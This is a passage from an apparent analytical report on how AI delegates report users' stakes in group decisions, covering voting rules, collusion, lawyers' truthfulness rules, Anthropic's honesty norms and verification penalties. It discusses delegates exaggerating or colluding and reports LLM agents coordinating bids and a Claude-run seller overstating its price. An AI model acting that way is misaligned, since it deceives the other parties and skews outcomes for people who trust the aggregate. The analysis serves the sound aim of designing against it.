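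Suppose Ben has a stake of −2 in one decision and −1 in another. Swapping the two claims would make him more likely to win the decision he cares less about and less likely to win the other. This would leave him worse off, as long as he has no reason to expect different claims from Ana on the two decisions. Under the quota, Ben reports which decision he cares about more instead of how much he cares, and he has no reason to lie about that.

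He still has to misstate some stakes when his true ones don't fit the quotas exactly. If he has a 50% chance of feeling strongly about each decision and must claim to feel strongly about exactly half of them, he has to misstate his intensity on an average of 19% of decisions when there are four, and 4% when there are 100. The share of forced misstatements is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions.

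Linking even a few decisions helps. In a longer draft from 2004, Jackson and Sonnenschein consider objects that each go to one of two people. Each person is equally likely to value an object at 1 or 10. Tossing a coin for each object yields an average value of 5.50 per object, and always giving it to whoever values it more would yield 7.75. The best rule that links two objects yields 7.19, three quarters of the possible improvement, and linking six yields 7.69.

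The theorem in Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) covers any number of people and almost any kind of decision. As the number of linked decisions grows, a participant who is as honest as the quotas allow, whatever the others do, gets close to the result they would get if everyone were fully honest. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a definition in the paper, but the theorem still holds.

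Honesty is only nearly optimal, though, and only over many decisions. A delegate that finds out which decisions will be close can still gain something by saving its strong claims for them. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) credits Rafael Hortala-Vallve with a 2010 proof that, without payments, no nontrivial rule for a finite number of yes-or-no decisions makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others report. So a rule that meets this standard without payments effectively has to ignore how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

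#### What the designer has to know

The quotas have to match how often people really feel strongly. If Ben has an unusual year and objects strongly to nearly everything, the quota forces his delegate to play down some real harms. Ball and Kattwinkel calculated the effect of a poor match for a doctor who prescribes one of three drugs to each of 200 patients, with a quota for each drug. Even if the regulator setting the quotas knows the true needs of the population, chance variation among the patients can cause up to 10% of them, on average, to get the wrong drug. With many patients and a quota that is one percentage point too low for one drug, fewer than 2% get the wrong one. No other rule without payments can guarantee a smaller error from such a mismatch.

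A designer who knows less can ask people to rank the decisions by importance. In a version that Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest for two people, each also votes on every decision, and when they disagree, the one who ranked that decision higher wins. The designer only has to assume that people are as likely to feel strongly for a proposal as against it.

The decisions also have to be similar enough for one quota to make sense, and participants must not be able to withdraw from some of them afterwards. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, a seller has ten items. She would sell five of them only for 8 or more, and would give the other five away. The quota lets her claim a high minimum on only five items. She claims it on the five she would give away, then withdraws the others from sale, and gets an average of 4.5 for each of the five instead of 3. A delegate could easily do the same if the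 organiser let it opt out of a decision after seeing the result.

#### When several delegates misreport together

Jackson and Sonnenschein also prove that the gain from collusion disappears as the number of decisions grows, provided the aggregator compares the pattern of participants' joint claims with the pattern that independent, honest people would produce. If a group's claims differ too much from that pattern, the aggregator replaces them with random ones.

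This defence may not suit delegates. Ben and Caro both dislike noise, so their honest claims would often coincide, and delegates that run on the same model may also make the same errors. The check could wrongly flag either as collusion and replace both households' claims with random numbers. To avoid this, the designer would have to know how strongly the neighbours' true stakes are normally correlated. Even then, as Jackson and Sonnenschein acknowledge, honesty would no longer guarantee anyone a good result if the others were dishonest.

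### Quadratic voting with credits

Quadratic voting also discourages piling votes on one matter, by making each additional vote there take more credits than the last. Casting v votes takes v² credits, so one vote takes 1, two take 4 and ten take 100.

The square has a particular purpose. Suppose a participant has a stake of u and thinks that each vote has a chance p of changing the outcome. Casting v votes then brings an expected gain of p·u·v. If the votes cost v², the gain minus the cost is largest at

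v = p·u / 2.

If everyone has the same p, they cast votes in proportion to their true stakes, so the sum of the votes has the same sign as the sum of the stakes. With a constant price per vote, people would buy either no votes or as many as they could.

In the original proposal by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl, people pay for votes with money. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, analyse a version that gives everyone the same number of credits instead. With 100 credits each, honest delegates in the yard would cast these votes:

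| | Votes on workshop | Votes on greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +9.8 | −2.0 |
| Ben | −3.7 | +9.3 |
| Caro | −8.3 | −5.5 |
| Total | −2.2 | +1.8 |

As with points, the greenhouse goes ahead and the workshop fails, because Caro still has as much influence as Ana. But Ana's delegate can't save the workshop by putting everything on it, because that would raise her votes only from 9.8 to 10, and she would need more than 12.

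A delegate can still gain by predicting which decisions will be close. If Ana's delegate realises that it can't win the vote on the workshop, it can spend 15 credits against the greenhouse instead of 4. This raises her votes against the greenhouse from 2 to nearly 4, which is enough to stop it and spare her a loss of 6. In general, a delegate does best to cast more votes where they are more likely to change the outcome, so the votes match the stakes only if nobody knows which decisions will be close.

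#### Why groups get votes more cheaply

One participant needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, while ten participants casting one vote each need only 10 in total. This is intended when ten people really care, but it also rewards anyone who can spread a claim over several participants.

Suppose one delegate wants to cast 8 votes for a playground and 2 for a bike rack, and another wants the reverse. Each would spend 8² + 2² = 68 credits. If both instead cast 5 votes for each project, each project still gets 10 votes, but each delegate spends only 50 credits. Georgescu and colleagues study deals like this one, in which some members gain and none spends more, and they call collusion the most concerning disadvantage of quadratic voting.

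The gain is larger when each participant cares about only one project. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, a 2025 analysis of voting rules for blockchain communities, calculates that two such voters can each multiply their voting power by √2 by spending half their credits on the other's project. With 100 credits each, both projects would get 14.1 votes instead of 10. As in the deal over the shed and the pond, each delegate claims a false interest while staying within its budget.

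False identities make this even easier. Under quadratic voting, someone with 100 credits in one account can cast 10 votes on a project, but with the same credits split evenly across ten accounts they can cast 31.6. Splitting points between accounts gains nothing under a plain point budget, so quadratic voting depends even more than a point budget on reliable identity checks.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious a problem collusion is. According to Georgescu and colleagues, Weyl's work shows that quadratic voting is somewhat robust against certain forms of collusion and fraud. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) suggests that collusion may be impossible to avoid in any kind of voting, since forming a political party is a form of collusion. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), which applies the same square-root idea to funding, notes that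 the best defence depends on whether people know and trust each other, as in a small town, or are strangers, as in a blockchain community. Delegates may weaken the protection that comes from being strangers, because they make it easier to find partners for collusion.

#### Using up other people's credits

Equal credits also give power to whoever decides what the group votes on, a concern the economist Robin Hanson mentions in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Suppose Ana proposes cutting down a tree that Caro loves. Ana and Ben don't care about the tree, but losing it would be worth −20 to Caro. An honest delegate for Caro spends about two thirds of her credits defending the tree. That leaves her with 4.9 votes against the workshop instead of 8.3, and the workshop passes by 1.2.

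Ana has not misreported any stake, so an audit of her delegate's votes would find nothing wrong. A delegate could produce dozens of proposals like this. The same trick works under a point budget. An organiser who uses either rule should therefore limit who can add proposals, for example by requiring support from several households before a vote.

### Sharing in proportion to bids

Some resources can be divided, so they don't require a yes-or-no decision. Under the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed for communication networks in 1997, everyone submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the resource in proportion to it. The bids could be in credits instead of money, but the credits would need other uses. Otherwise, everyone would bid all of them and the shares would be equal.

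Because people pay what they bid, they have a reason to bid less than the resource is worth to them. Suppose all the hours in a shared garage are worth 20 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and half the hours are worth half as much. If each bids selfishly and correctly anticipates the other, Ana bids 4.44 and Ben bids 2.22. Ana gets two thirds of the hours and Ben gets one third, for a total value of 16.7, compared with 20 if Ana got all the hours. In theory, selfish bidding under this rule always preserves at least three quarters of the best possible value.

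In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested the rule with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. The agents could not send messages but learned about earlier bids after each round. When prompted to maximise their gain in the current round only, they converged on the selfish bids that theory predicts. When prompted to maximise their total gain over several rounds, they changed their bids slowly and experimented little.

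A third prompt explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would save money. It instructed the agents to signal cooperation with a low bid and to punish anyone who took advantage. Over ten rounds, two agents given this prompt lowered their bids together until they were close to the best joint result. If the resource is worth 2 to each agent, each gains 0.5 when both bid selfishly at 0.5, and 0.9 when both bid 0.1.

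Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when given the opportunity. But the prompt explained the strategy, so this part of the experiment is better evidence of whether agents can carry it out than of whether they would think of it.

The cooperation also had limits. When there were more agents and they saw only the sum of the bids, they behaved erratically and did not reach the best joint result. To prevent joint bidding, an organiser might therefore publish only totals, though erratic bids could also give the resource to the wrong people. In a related game about production quantities, two agents had settled on 3.75 units each, but one raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round and 5.25 in the tenth and last.

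This kind of coordination does less harm than joint exaggeration in the yard. If all bidders halve their bids, everyone gets the same share as before and only the organiser collects less. If only two do, a third bidder gets a larger share. The cooperating agents understate what the resource is worth to them, so the experiment doesn't show whether delegates would exaggerate together under a rule that rewards it.

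### Giving up on intensity

An organiser can also stop asking how much people care and hold a plain vote, where exaggerated stakes have no effect. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, two people make a single decision between two options, without payments. A plain vote with a coin toss for ties then brings the highest total value of any rule that gives them no reason to lie and treats both people and both options alike.

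In a plain vote, the delegate also only has to know which side its principal is on. *Generative AI voting* (2026) offers some evidence that language models vote more consistently on simpler ballots. It compared the choices of more than 50,000 simulated voters with people's choices in 363 real elections. The choices were significantly less consistent on complex ballots than in simple majority elections. These models were imitating voters, and a delegate that can question its principal may do better.

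In a plain vote, a minority can lose something it cares about far more than the majority does. With m people in the majority and k in the minority, the vote gives the wrong result when the minority's average stake is more than m/k times the majority's. In the yard, m/k is 2. Ana's stake in the workshop is 2.7 times the average of Ben's and Caro's, and Ben's stake in the greenhouse is 3.6 times the average of the other two, so the vote gets both projects wrong. In a vote of 90 to 10, the result would be wrong only if the minority cared more than nine times as much on average. Ignoring how much people have at stake therefore does the most harm in close votes and when a few people bear most of the effects.

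With three or more options, the organiser can ask for rankings, which preserve more information. A ranking still doesn't distinguish someone who barely prefers their first choice from someone who can't bear the second, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies.

If a plain vote loses too much, letting people express a little intensity may be enough. Jackson and Sonnenschein point out that their rule for two linked decisions works the same way as giving each person three votes and requiring at least one on each decision. In the yard, Ana would cast two votes for the workshop and one against the greenhouse, Ben would cast one against the workshop and two for the greenhouse, and Caro would cast two against the workshop and one against the greenhouse. The workshop would lose by one vote, and a coin toss would decide the greenhouse. By exaggerating, a delegate could at most move one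 vote from one decision to the other.

### What each rule needs

| Rule | Needs several decisions? | Needs reliable identities? | Assumes equal entitlement to influence? | Result of honest reports in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Greenhouse only |
| Quotas on strong claims | Yes, preferably many similar ones | Yes | Yes, if everyone has the same quotas | Workshop fails, coin toss for greenhouse |
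| Quadratic voting with credits | Yes | Yes, especially | Yes | Greenhouse only |
| Proportional sharing, paid in money | No | No | No, richer people can get more | Not applicable |
| Plain vote | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |

Proportional sharing doesn't need reliable identities when people pay in money, because two bids of 5 under different names cost the same and bring the same total share as one bid of 10. If the organiser instead gives credits to each participant, someone who registers a false identity gets extra credits and can use them to get a larger share.

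A budget doesn't help with a single yes-or-no decision, because every delegate would use all of it on that decision. The result would be a head count, as it is when capped reports are simply added up, so the organiser might as well hold a plain vote. A housing association or a committee that decides dozens of similar matters a year, and knows who its members are, has more reason to use quotas or credits. Quotas are probably safer if members are likely to swap votes, because a delegate that uses a strong claim on someone else's project can't replace it by spreading its influence more thinly.

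No rule in the table is certain to approve both yard projects, even though both have positive true totals. The three that ration influence over yes-or-no decisions treat every household as if it had the same amount at stake overall. Many people would defend that as fair, since it gives Caro as much say as Ana over the yard they share, but it also gives full influence to people who hardly care. Suppose a fourth household moves in and is indifferent to both projects. It would also get 100 points, enough to change the result on either project, and its delegate could offer them to Ana in exchange for support on something else next month. The organiser could give points only to households that a project affects, but then every delegate would have a reason to claim that its principal is affected.

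## Deciding what a delegate may claim for its user

Payments and budgets change what a delegate gains by exaggerating. A provider or an organiser can also restrict what the delegate may claim. The options range from letting it make whatever claim helps its user most to requiring it to tell everyone else the truth while still working for its user. Most people would like their neighbours to have honest delegates, but they may not choose one for themselves.

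### Why users may prefer a delegate that exaggerates

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose a delegate. The table shows what each of them gets, with Ana's result first:

| | Ben's delegate is honest | Ben's delegate exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegate is honest | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana's delegate exaggerates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben's delegate is honest, Ana gets 3 with an honest delegate and 4 with one that exaggerates. If Ben's delegate exaggerates, she gets 1 with an honest delegate and 2 with one that exaggerates. She gains 1 by choosing the exaggerating delegate in either case, and so does Ben, so both choose delegates that exaggerate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each with honest delegates.

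The table's figures are invented, but haggling can produce a similar pattern. Suppose the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each delegate reports its user's limit, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's reported limit is at least as high as the seller's. If both delegates are honest, each side gains 8.3 on average (3 in the table's units). If the buyer's delegate knows that the seller's is honest, it does best by reporting two thirds of the buyer's true limit, which brings the buyer 11.1 (4 in the table's units) and the seller 3.7 (1.3). If both misstate their limits, each side gains 7.0 (2.5) in the standard solution.

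What a delegate should claim can depend on the decision rule. When Ana and Ben divided the garage and the garden using the adjusted winner procedure, Ana got 51.6 points when her report was honest and Ben's was false, but only 27.3 when both reports were false. Someone who expects to face an exaggerator under that rule may do better with an honest delegate.

Neighbours who keep meeting also have some reason to be honest. Suppose Ana's delegate stays honest until Ben's exaggerates, then exaggerates in every later decision. If Ben's delegate exaggerates first, Ben gains 1 once and loses 1 in each later decision, so he does at least as well by staying honest if the chance of another decision is always at least one half. But Ana has to notice that Ben's delegate exaggerated, and she can't see his stakes.

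### What a lawyer may say for a client

Lawyers face the same conflict between loyalty and honesty. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1(a), quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, forbids a lawyer to knowingly "make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person." Most US states base their own rules on the association's.

According to the official comment on the rule, some statements "ordinarily are not taken as statements of material fact" under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation". These include estimates of what the thing being traded is worth and "a party's intentions as to an acceptable settlement of a claim", so a lawyer can usually overstate the least a client would accept. Legal Ethics Texas' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020) quotes a Texas comment that exempts estimates of value because people view them as "matters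 of opinion or conjecture".

The law firm Stinson gives an example on its website of a lawyer who is buying a company for a client, with an expert valuation of $15 a share and authority to pay that much. Stinson asks whether the lawyer may say that the shares are worth only $10 and that $12 is "all I will offer." The comment would ordinarily excuse both statements, because the first is an estimate of value and the second concerns an acceptable price. Denying having the valuation would be a false statement of fact.

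The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) describes an ethics committee's example of a forbidden claim, in which a lawyer misstates a cost that will be only $20 per employee. The committee would typically not treat what a lawyer says about a client's goals or willingness to compromise as a statement of material fact. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* reports that ABA Formal Opinion 06-439 also gives negotiators some leeway but warns that this leeway has limits.

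The rule applies only to statements the lawyer knows are false. If Ben tells his delegate that the workshop would cost him 20, and the delegate believes him and repeats it, the delegate would not break an equivalent rule. But a lawyer who affirms someone else's statement while knowing it is false commits a misrepresentation, according to the comments in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*. Under the same comments, a lawyer has no general duty to tell the other side relevant facts.

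Some states are stricter. *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* in the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct leaves out the word "material", so even an unimportant false statement of fact can break it. A lawyer could still argue that giving a false limit price is allowed because nobody takes such a figure as a statement of fact.

This argument depends on how the listener interprets the claim. An experienced negotiator hears "$12 is all I will offer" and expects a higher offer later. An aggregator that requests the most Ana would pay and adds her answer to a total treats that answer as fact. The comment's reason for excusing a false limit therefore doesn't apply to a group decision. An organiser can remove any doubt by publishing exactly what each figure means and that the aggregator will treat it as fact.

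### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains its models using *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. It gives an example of Claude as a delegate, negotiating for one person against an AI agent that represents another. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party "without representing their interests in the negotiation". More generally, it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with".

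Anthropic's rule for Claude is stricter than the lawyers' rule, because it makes no exception for limit prices and rules out even white lies. But Claude may withhold information. If Ana would pay Ben up to 15 for his consent to the workshop, her delegate can offer 11 and decline to say whether she would go higher. The offer makes no claim about her limit, but saying "11 is the most she can pay" would misstate it.

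Anthropic also exempts performative assertions, such as the arguments in a persuasive essay, which both sides know do not directly express the speaker's own views. Rowan's cowboy plea probably qualifies, since his colleagues knew he was joking. A false limit price would not normally qualify, because it works only if the other side might believe it. Anthropic defines deception partly by a lack of consent, and Ben's willingness to negotiate is weak evidence that he agreed to let Ana's delegate mislead him, though someone could argue that negotiators consent to bluffing.

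The honesty standard covers only Claude's own assertions. If Ben asks Claude to draft a letter that doubles his complaint and then sends it himself, Claude should decide whether to help under Anthropic's principles on avoiding harm, which call for weighing the possible harm against the benefits. Claude could therefore help a user write an exaggerated claim that it should refuse to make as the user's delegate. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

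Microsoft published its own code of conduct for AI models in September 2026. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) lists "Don't deceive users" among the norms the two companies share. Taken literally, that phrase protects Ana, but not Ben, from Ana's delegate. An organiser should therefore check that a provider's rule covers everyone the delegate deals with.

A written norm also doesn't guarantee honest behaviour. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that he wouldn't claim Claude always follows the constitution. In the grocery experiment described earlier, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its minimum price by about a dollar, though it may have treated the simulated market as role-play.

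### Testing the norms on three sentences

Suppose Ana's delegate makes three claims to the group. It says the only workshop for rent nearby has closed, which it knows is false. It says Ana would pay up to 50 for the new one, when her limit is 30. It also says, "This would mean everything to her."

| | The closed workshop | The limit of 50 | "This would mean everything to her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Rule 4.1 and its comment | Forbidden if the fact is material | Ordinarily allowed in a negotiation, doubtful in a report to an aggregator | Ordinarily allowed |
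| Anthropic's constitution | Forbidden | Forbidden, but the delegate may decline to give a limit | Forbidden if it misrepresents how much she cares |

The norms differ most on the limit price, but the plea is the hardest claim to judge. Lawyers can defend it as an opinion. Anthropic allows appeals to emotion only if they are "accurate and relevant", and this one is inaccurate if Ana would be only mildly pleased. But nobody takes "everything" literally, and a delegate can't tell how much Ana would have to care for the phrase to be acceptable.

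An organiser could ask delegates for comparisons instead of pleas. If a delegate says "Ana would give up her new kitchen for this", Ana can confirm or deny it. The comparison doesn't put her stakes and another user's on a common scale, but it gives the delegate less room to exaggerate. Delegates could also quote their users' own words and identify them as quotations. That would show who made each claim, though users may exaggerate too.

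### Honest delegates as shared infrastructure

One proposal is to develop honest delegates as infrastructure that everyone can use. Each delegate would give its user's true limits to a neutral intermediary, which would suggest a deal without revealing those limits to the other side.

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule for a sale like the one above can complete every worthwhile deal if both sides report to their own advantage, either can walk away, and nobody subsidises the trade. For example, suppose the buyer would pay 60 and the seller would accept 40. In the standard solution, the buyer reports 48.3 and the seller 51.7, so they miss a deal worth 20. Under this solution, 44% of worthwhile deals fail. Most of these are small, so the loss is about 16% of the possible gain, but no rule that meets those conditions can do better. Delegates that always reported their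 users' true limits could recover that 16%.

Delegates would not recover the missed deal just by avoiding lies. A buyer's delegate could offer 48.3, refuse to say more and still miss it without lying. The proposal works only if delegates also answer truthfully when the intermediary asks for a limit.

An honest delegate can also lose badly to one that exaggerates. In the same example, if a seller's delegate knows that buyers report honestly, its best move is to claim a minimum of 60. The honest buyer reports a maximum of 60, they trade at that price, and the seller takes the whole gain of 20. A buyer who found out would probably switch to a different delegate.

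Delegates could avoid this if they could reliably recognise one another. An honest delegate would then reveal its limit only if the other side had also committed to honesty, and would otherwise bargain without revealing it. In the payoff table, two honest delegates would get 3 each, while an honest delegate and an exaggerator would get roughly 2 each. A user who expected to meet honest delegates would therefore no longer gain by switching to an exaggerator.

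This solution works better in bargaining than in a group decision. An aggregator needs a figure from Ana, and if her delegate withholds it because Ben's delegate is untrustworthy, she loses her influence over the result. If the delegates share infrastructure, they could also all have the same fault, such as overstating complaints about noise.

### Steering people's choice of delegate

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that an organiser should influence which agents people deploy before those agents start to interact. They treat the choice of models, instructions and tools as a game in itself, in which people can end up with an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached.

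In one example, two people bargain over a contract through agents. Each chooses a strong or a cheap model, and the second person can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool improves the deal somewhat but shifts bargaining power to its owner. When they choose independently, both pick the cheap model, the second person adds the tool, and each ends up with 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have had 3.91 and 4.23.

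Banning the tool raises their combined result from 7.80 to 8.47. The first person now gets 4.62, but the second gets 3.85, slightly less than before the ban, and so would have a reason to oppose it or get round it. If an organiser banned exaggeration in the game between Ana and Ben, both would gain, but someone with an unusually skilful delegate might lose, as the second person does here.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also show that an organiser can sometimes steer people by promising payments it never has to make. Suppose two people both do worse if one's agent uses free text and the other's uses structured messages. The organiser promises a bonus to anyone who uses free text when the other person doesn't. Both then choose free text, so neither collects the bonus.

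The trick depends on free text already being stable once both users have chosen it. Honesty isn't stable in the game between Ana and Ben, because each can gain 1 by abandoning it. An organiser would have to pay each honest user more than 1 every time, or detect and fine the exaggerators. Simply recommending honest delegates would not change anyone's best choice.

The researchers tested the approach on recorded bargaining results for 13 models. If each side picks the model that serves it best, the only stable pair is Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Allowing only Gemini models, with one outdated version excluded, raised the combined gain by about 11%. If the outdated version was also allowed, people could settle on a worse result than they would get with no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for users when both followed the recommendation, raised the combined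 gain by nearly 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original gain.

These results show that the list of permitted models can matter, but nobody in the study chose a delegate, and the models are now old. The study measured how much the two sides gained but not whether the agents told the truth, so a list that does well on this test could still include delegates that lie.

Some people would object that markets may correct such problems on their own and that a badly designed restriction can discourage useful tools. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some interactions need no intervention and call for methods to identify the ones that do. A group that already uses a truthful rule and has little reason to fear collusion probably needs less control over its delegates than one that just adds up the reports.

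### The case for letting every side have an advocate

The opposite view is that a delegate owes loyalty to its user, and everyone else can hire delegates of their own. Hope Todd, writing for the D.C. Bar, says negotiation often involves some deception and that Rule 4.1 "permits a degree of guile". An advocate that insists on presenting its client's case modestly may leave the client worse off, especially if the client already struggles to be heard.

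Partisan delegates also do little harm to a simple sum of users' stakes if they all exaggerate by the same factor. Users would have delegates wholly on their side, and nobody would have to police the wording of every message.

But even if everyone has a delegate, the delegates may differ in model, instructions and willingness to exaggerate, and Ana lost the workshop when her delegate inflated less than the others. The aggregator can't fix this by dividing every figure by a typical inflation ratio, because that leaves the sign of the total, and so the outcome, unchanged. Dividing each figure by that delegate's own ratio would work, but the aggregator would need to know the true stakes to calculate it.

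Lawyers also work under restraints that software lacks, so a delegate allowed to mislead people as a lawyer might wouldn't automatically have the same reasons to do it sparingly. Lawyers can lose their licences, and they often have to negotiate again with people they have misled. Many people also dislike lying, as the die-roll experiments showed.

The case for advocacy is stronger in a negotiation where both sides know that claims are unreliable, can refuse a deal and have similar delegates. It is weaker when an aggregator adds up the delegates' figures and the people who lose have to accept the result.

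### What could make an honesty norm hold

A provider may have reasons to require honesty even when its individual users have none. Anthropic argues that because Claude talks to so many people, even lies that seem justified in one conversation can damage trust in later ones. A large provider also has customers on both sides of many negotiations. Suppose 60% of people use its delegates, people are paired at random, and all other delegates exaggerate. In the payoff table, the provider's users average 2.2 if its delegates are honest and 2 if they exaggerate. Under the same assumptions, honesty gives the higher average for any provider with more than half the users.

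But one user of that provider could raise their average from 2.2 to 3.2 by switching to a delegate that exaggerates. If many people did so, the provider would lose the market share that made honesty worthwhile. A provider's rule against exaggeration is more likely to last if competitors adopt it too or if users get something in return, such as access to better deals.

Certification could let honest delegates recognise one another. Anthropic is considering a signed document that would verify the rules that bind an agent, and this document could carry such a certificate. The certificate would have to identify the exact version of the delegate and cover the user's instructions, since an honest model might behave differently when its user orders it to exaggerate. Its value would also depend on tests that can detect inflated stakes as well as false facts.

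Penalties can work even if people don't choose honest delegates, but someone has to detect the exaggeration. In the payoff table, exaggerating brings an extra 1, so a penalty deters it only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 1. If an auditor catches one exaggeration in 20, the penalty has to be more than 20, which is over five times the highest payoff anyone can get. Liability therefore suits false statements of fact and misstatements of a recorded limit price better than pleas about how much someone cares, which are harder to check.

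An organiser also has to decide who is liable. A rule against knowingly false claims would miss a user who gives a false figure to a delegate that doesn't detect the falsehood. Requiring users to sign their figures would make them responsible for them, but the provider should still be liable if the delegate later inflates those figures.

The organiser of a group decision can act more directly by admitting only certain delegates. A housing association could give every household the same delegate, with the same instructions, and accept figures from no other. This removes the choice that leads Ana and Ben to 2 each. Users could still inflate what they tell the delegate, and some would reasonably object to being represented by software the association controls, particularly in a dispute with the association.

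A less restrictive version separates advocacy from reporting, as courts do when lawyers argue for their clients and witnesses give evidence under oath. Each household could use any delegate it liked to argue its case, while the association's delegate would interview the household and submit the figure. Ana's advocate could then tell the neighbours that the workshop would mean everything to her, but the aggregator would use only the figure from her interview.

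## Checking claimed stakes and testing the system

A figure from a neutral interview can still be false, because the interviewer has only Ben's word for how much the workshop would bother him. An organiser can check some claims during a decision, and can also test the system beforehand using stakes that the organiser has assigned.

### What documents can support

Suppose Ben explains his −10 by saying that he works nights, that his bedroom faces the yard and that he can't bear the sound of a saw. His employer can confirm the first statement and a visitor can confirm the second, but nobody can confirm the third. Most claims about stakes mix facts and feelings like this, and checking the facts reveals little about how strong the feelings are. Two night workers with bedrooms on the yard could easily differ fivefold in how much they mind the noise. The organiser has good reason to doubt the −10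 if Ben invented the night shifts, but confirming that he works nights would not verify the figure.

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) analyses situations in which the truth limits what a person can claim. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) gives the example of someone with $10 in their pocket, who can say they have $20 but can't produce $20. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes such evidence as certificates that an agent can withhold but not counterfeit. Ben's night-shift rota is an example, since he can keep it to himself but a day worker has none to show.

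Partial checks can put honest people at a disadvantage. Suppose again that the neighbours reject any claim of more than 1.5 times the truth, and that the organiser wants to grant quiet hours to households that would lose at least 15. If the organiser accepts any claim of 15 or more, a household with a stake of 10 can get quiet hours by claiming 15. Requiring a claim of 22.5 excludes that household, but a household with a stake of 15 then has to exaggerate to qualify, and would miss out if its delegate were honest.

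The example has the same structure as one of Green and Laffont's. They showed that a designer can rely on honest reports without losing anything if the checks are nested, meaning that whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. The neighbours' limit isn't nested, because 10 can pass for 15 and 15 for 22.5, but 10 can't pass for 22.5. *Implementation with partial verification* (Singh and Wittman, 2001) suggests that the condition may be too restrictive.

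Strausz solves this by separating the claim from the evidence. The household reports its true stake of 15, and the organiser asks for evidence that would support a claim of 22.5, which a household with a stake of 10 couldn't provide. An organiser that knows its checks are lenient can therefore demand more proof than a claim seems to need, so that honest people don't have to inflate their figures.

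### Checking only the claims that matter

Checks take time and money, so an organiser will want to make few. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) works out the best rule for an organiser that can't use payments but can learn anyone's true stake at a known cost. Each participant either casts a plain vote, which counts as a fixed amount, or claims a specific figure, which the organiser reduces by the cost of checking it. The organiser adds up the votes and reduced claims, and checks a specific claim only if it is decisive, meaning that a plain vote from the same person would have changed the decision.

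Suppose a plain vote counts as 10 for or against, and a claim about stakes counts for 3 less than its stated size, to cover the check. Ana's claim of 30 counts as 27. Claims of −10 from Ben and −12 from Caro would count as only −7 and −9, so both do better with plain votes, which count as −10 each. The total is +7 and the workshop goes ahead. If Ana had cast a plain vote, the total would have been −10. Only her claim changes the result, so the organiser checks it and no others.

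If Ben claims −40 instead, the total becomes −20. His claim is now decisive, so the organiser checks it, finds the lie and approves the workshop. The penalty for a lie is losing the decision, so Ben gains nothing and nobody has to collect a fine.

Two false claims can still protect each other, as they did under the pivot payment. If Ben and Caro both claim −40, the total is −47. Replacing either claim with a plain vote would still leave −20, so neither claim is decisive and the organiser checks nothing. Checking a few non-decisive claims at random would make this riskier. False identities are also a problem, because an invented tenant can cast a plain vote worth 10 without being checked.

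Erlanson and Kleiner are concerned with facts that can be checked, such as the savings that merging companies promise to the European Commission, but no check would reveal how much Ben minds the noise. The plain vote is still useful for the part of a claim that rests on feelings, because it gives someone without documents a standard weight instead of none. But someone with a very large stake gets no more than that weight if they can't prove it.

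### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a lie is worth 10 to a user and the organiser checks one claim in ten at random. If a check always exposes the lie, the user expects to lose a tenth of the penalty, so the penalty must be above 100 to deter lying. If the organiser can also undo the decision when it finds a lie, the user keeps the 10 only nine times in ten, and a penalty above 90 is enough.

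Checks can be wrong. Suppose a check correctly flags 90% of exaggerators and wrongly flags 10% of honest users, and the penalty is F. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 × F = 0.09F for an exaggerator and 0.1 × 0.1 × F = 0.01F for an honest user. Only the difference of 0.08F deters lying, so F has to be above 125. That is more than four times Ana's whole stake in the workshop, and each honest user would lose an average of 1.25 per decision.

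Rare checks also make payments depend heavily on luck. Zhou and colleagues designed a payment rule for agents competing to be selected. It compensates for rare audits by dividing the audited part of each payment by the chance of an audit. Auditing each report with a 10% chance left the average payment unchanged, but the variance of payments was 15 times as high as under full auditing in one task and 30 times in the other. The auditor checked nobody in just over half of the rounds. The proof behind the rule assumes that agents care only about their average payment, but many people would not accept a small chance of a ruinous fine just because the average was unchanged.

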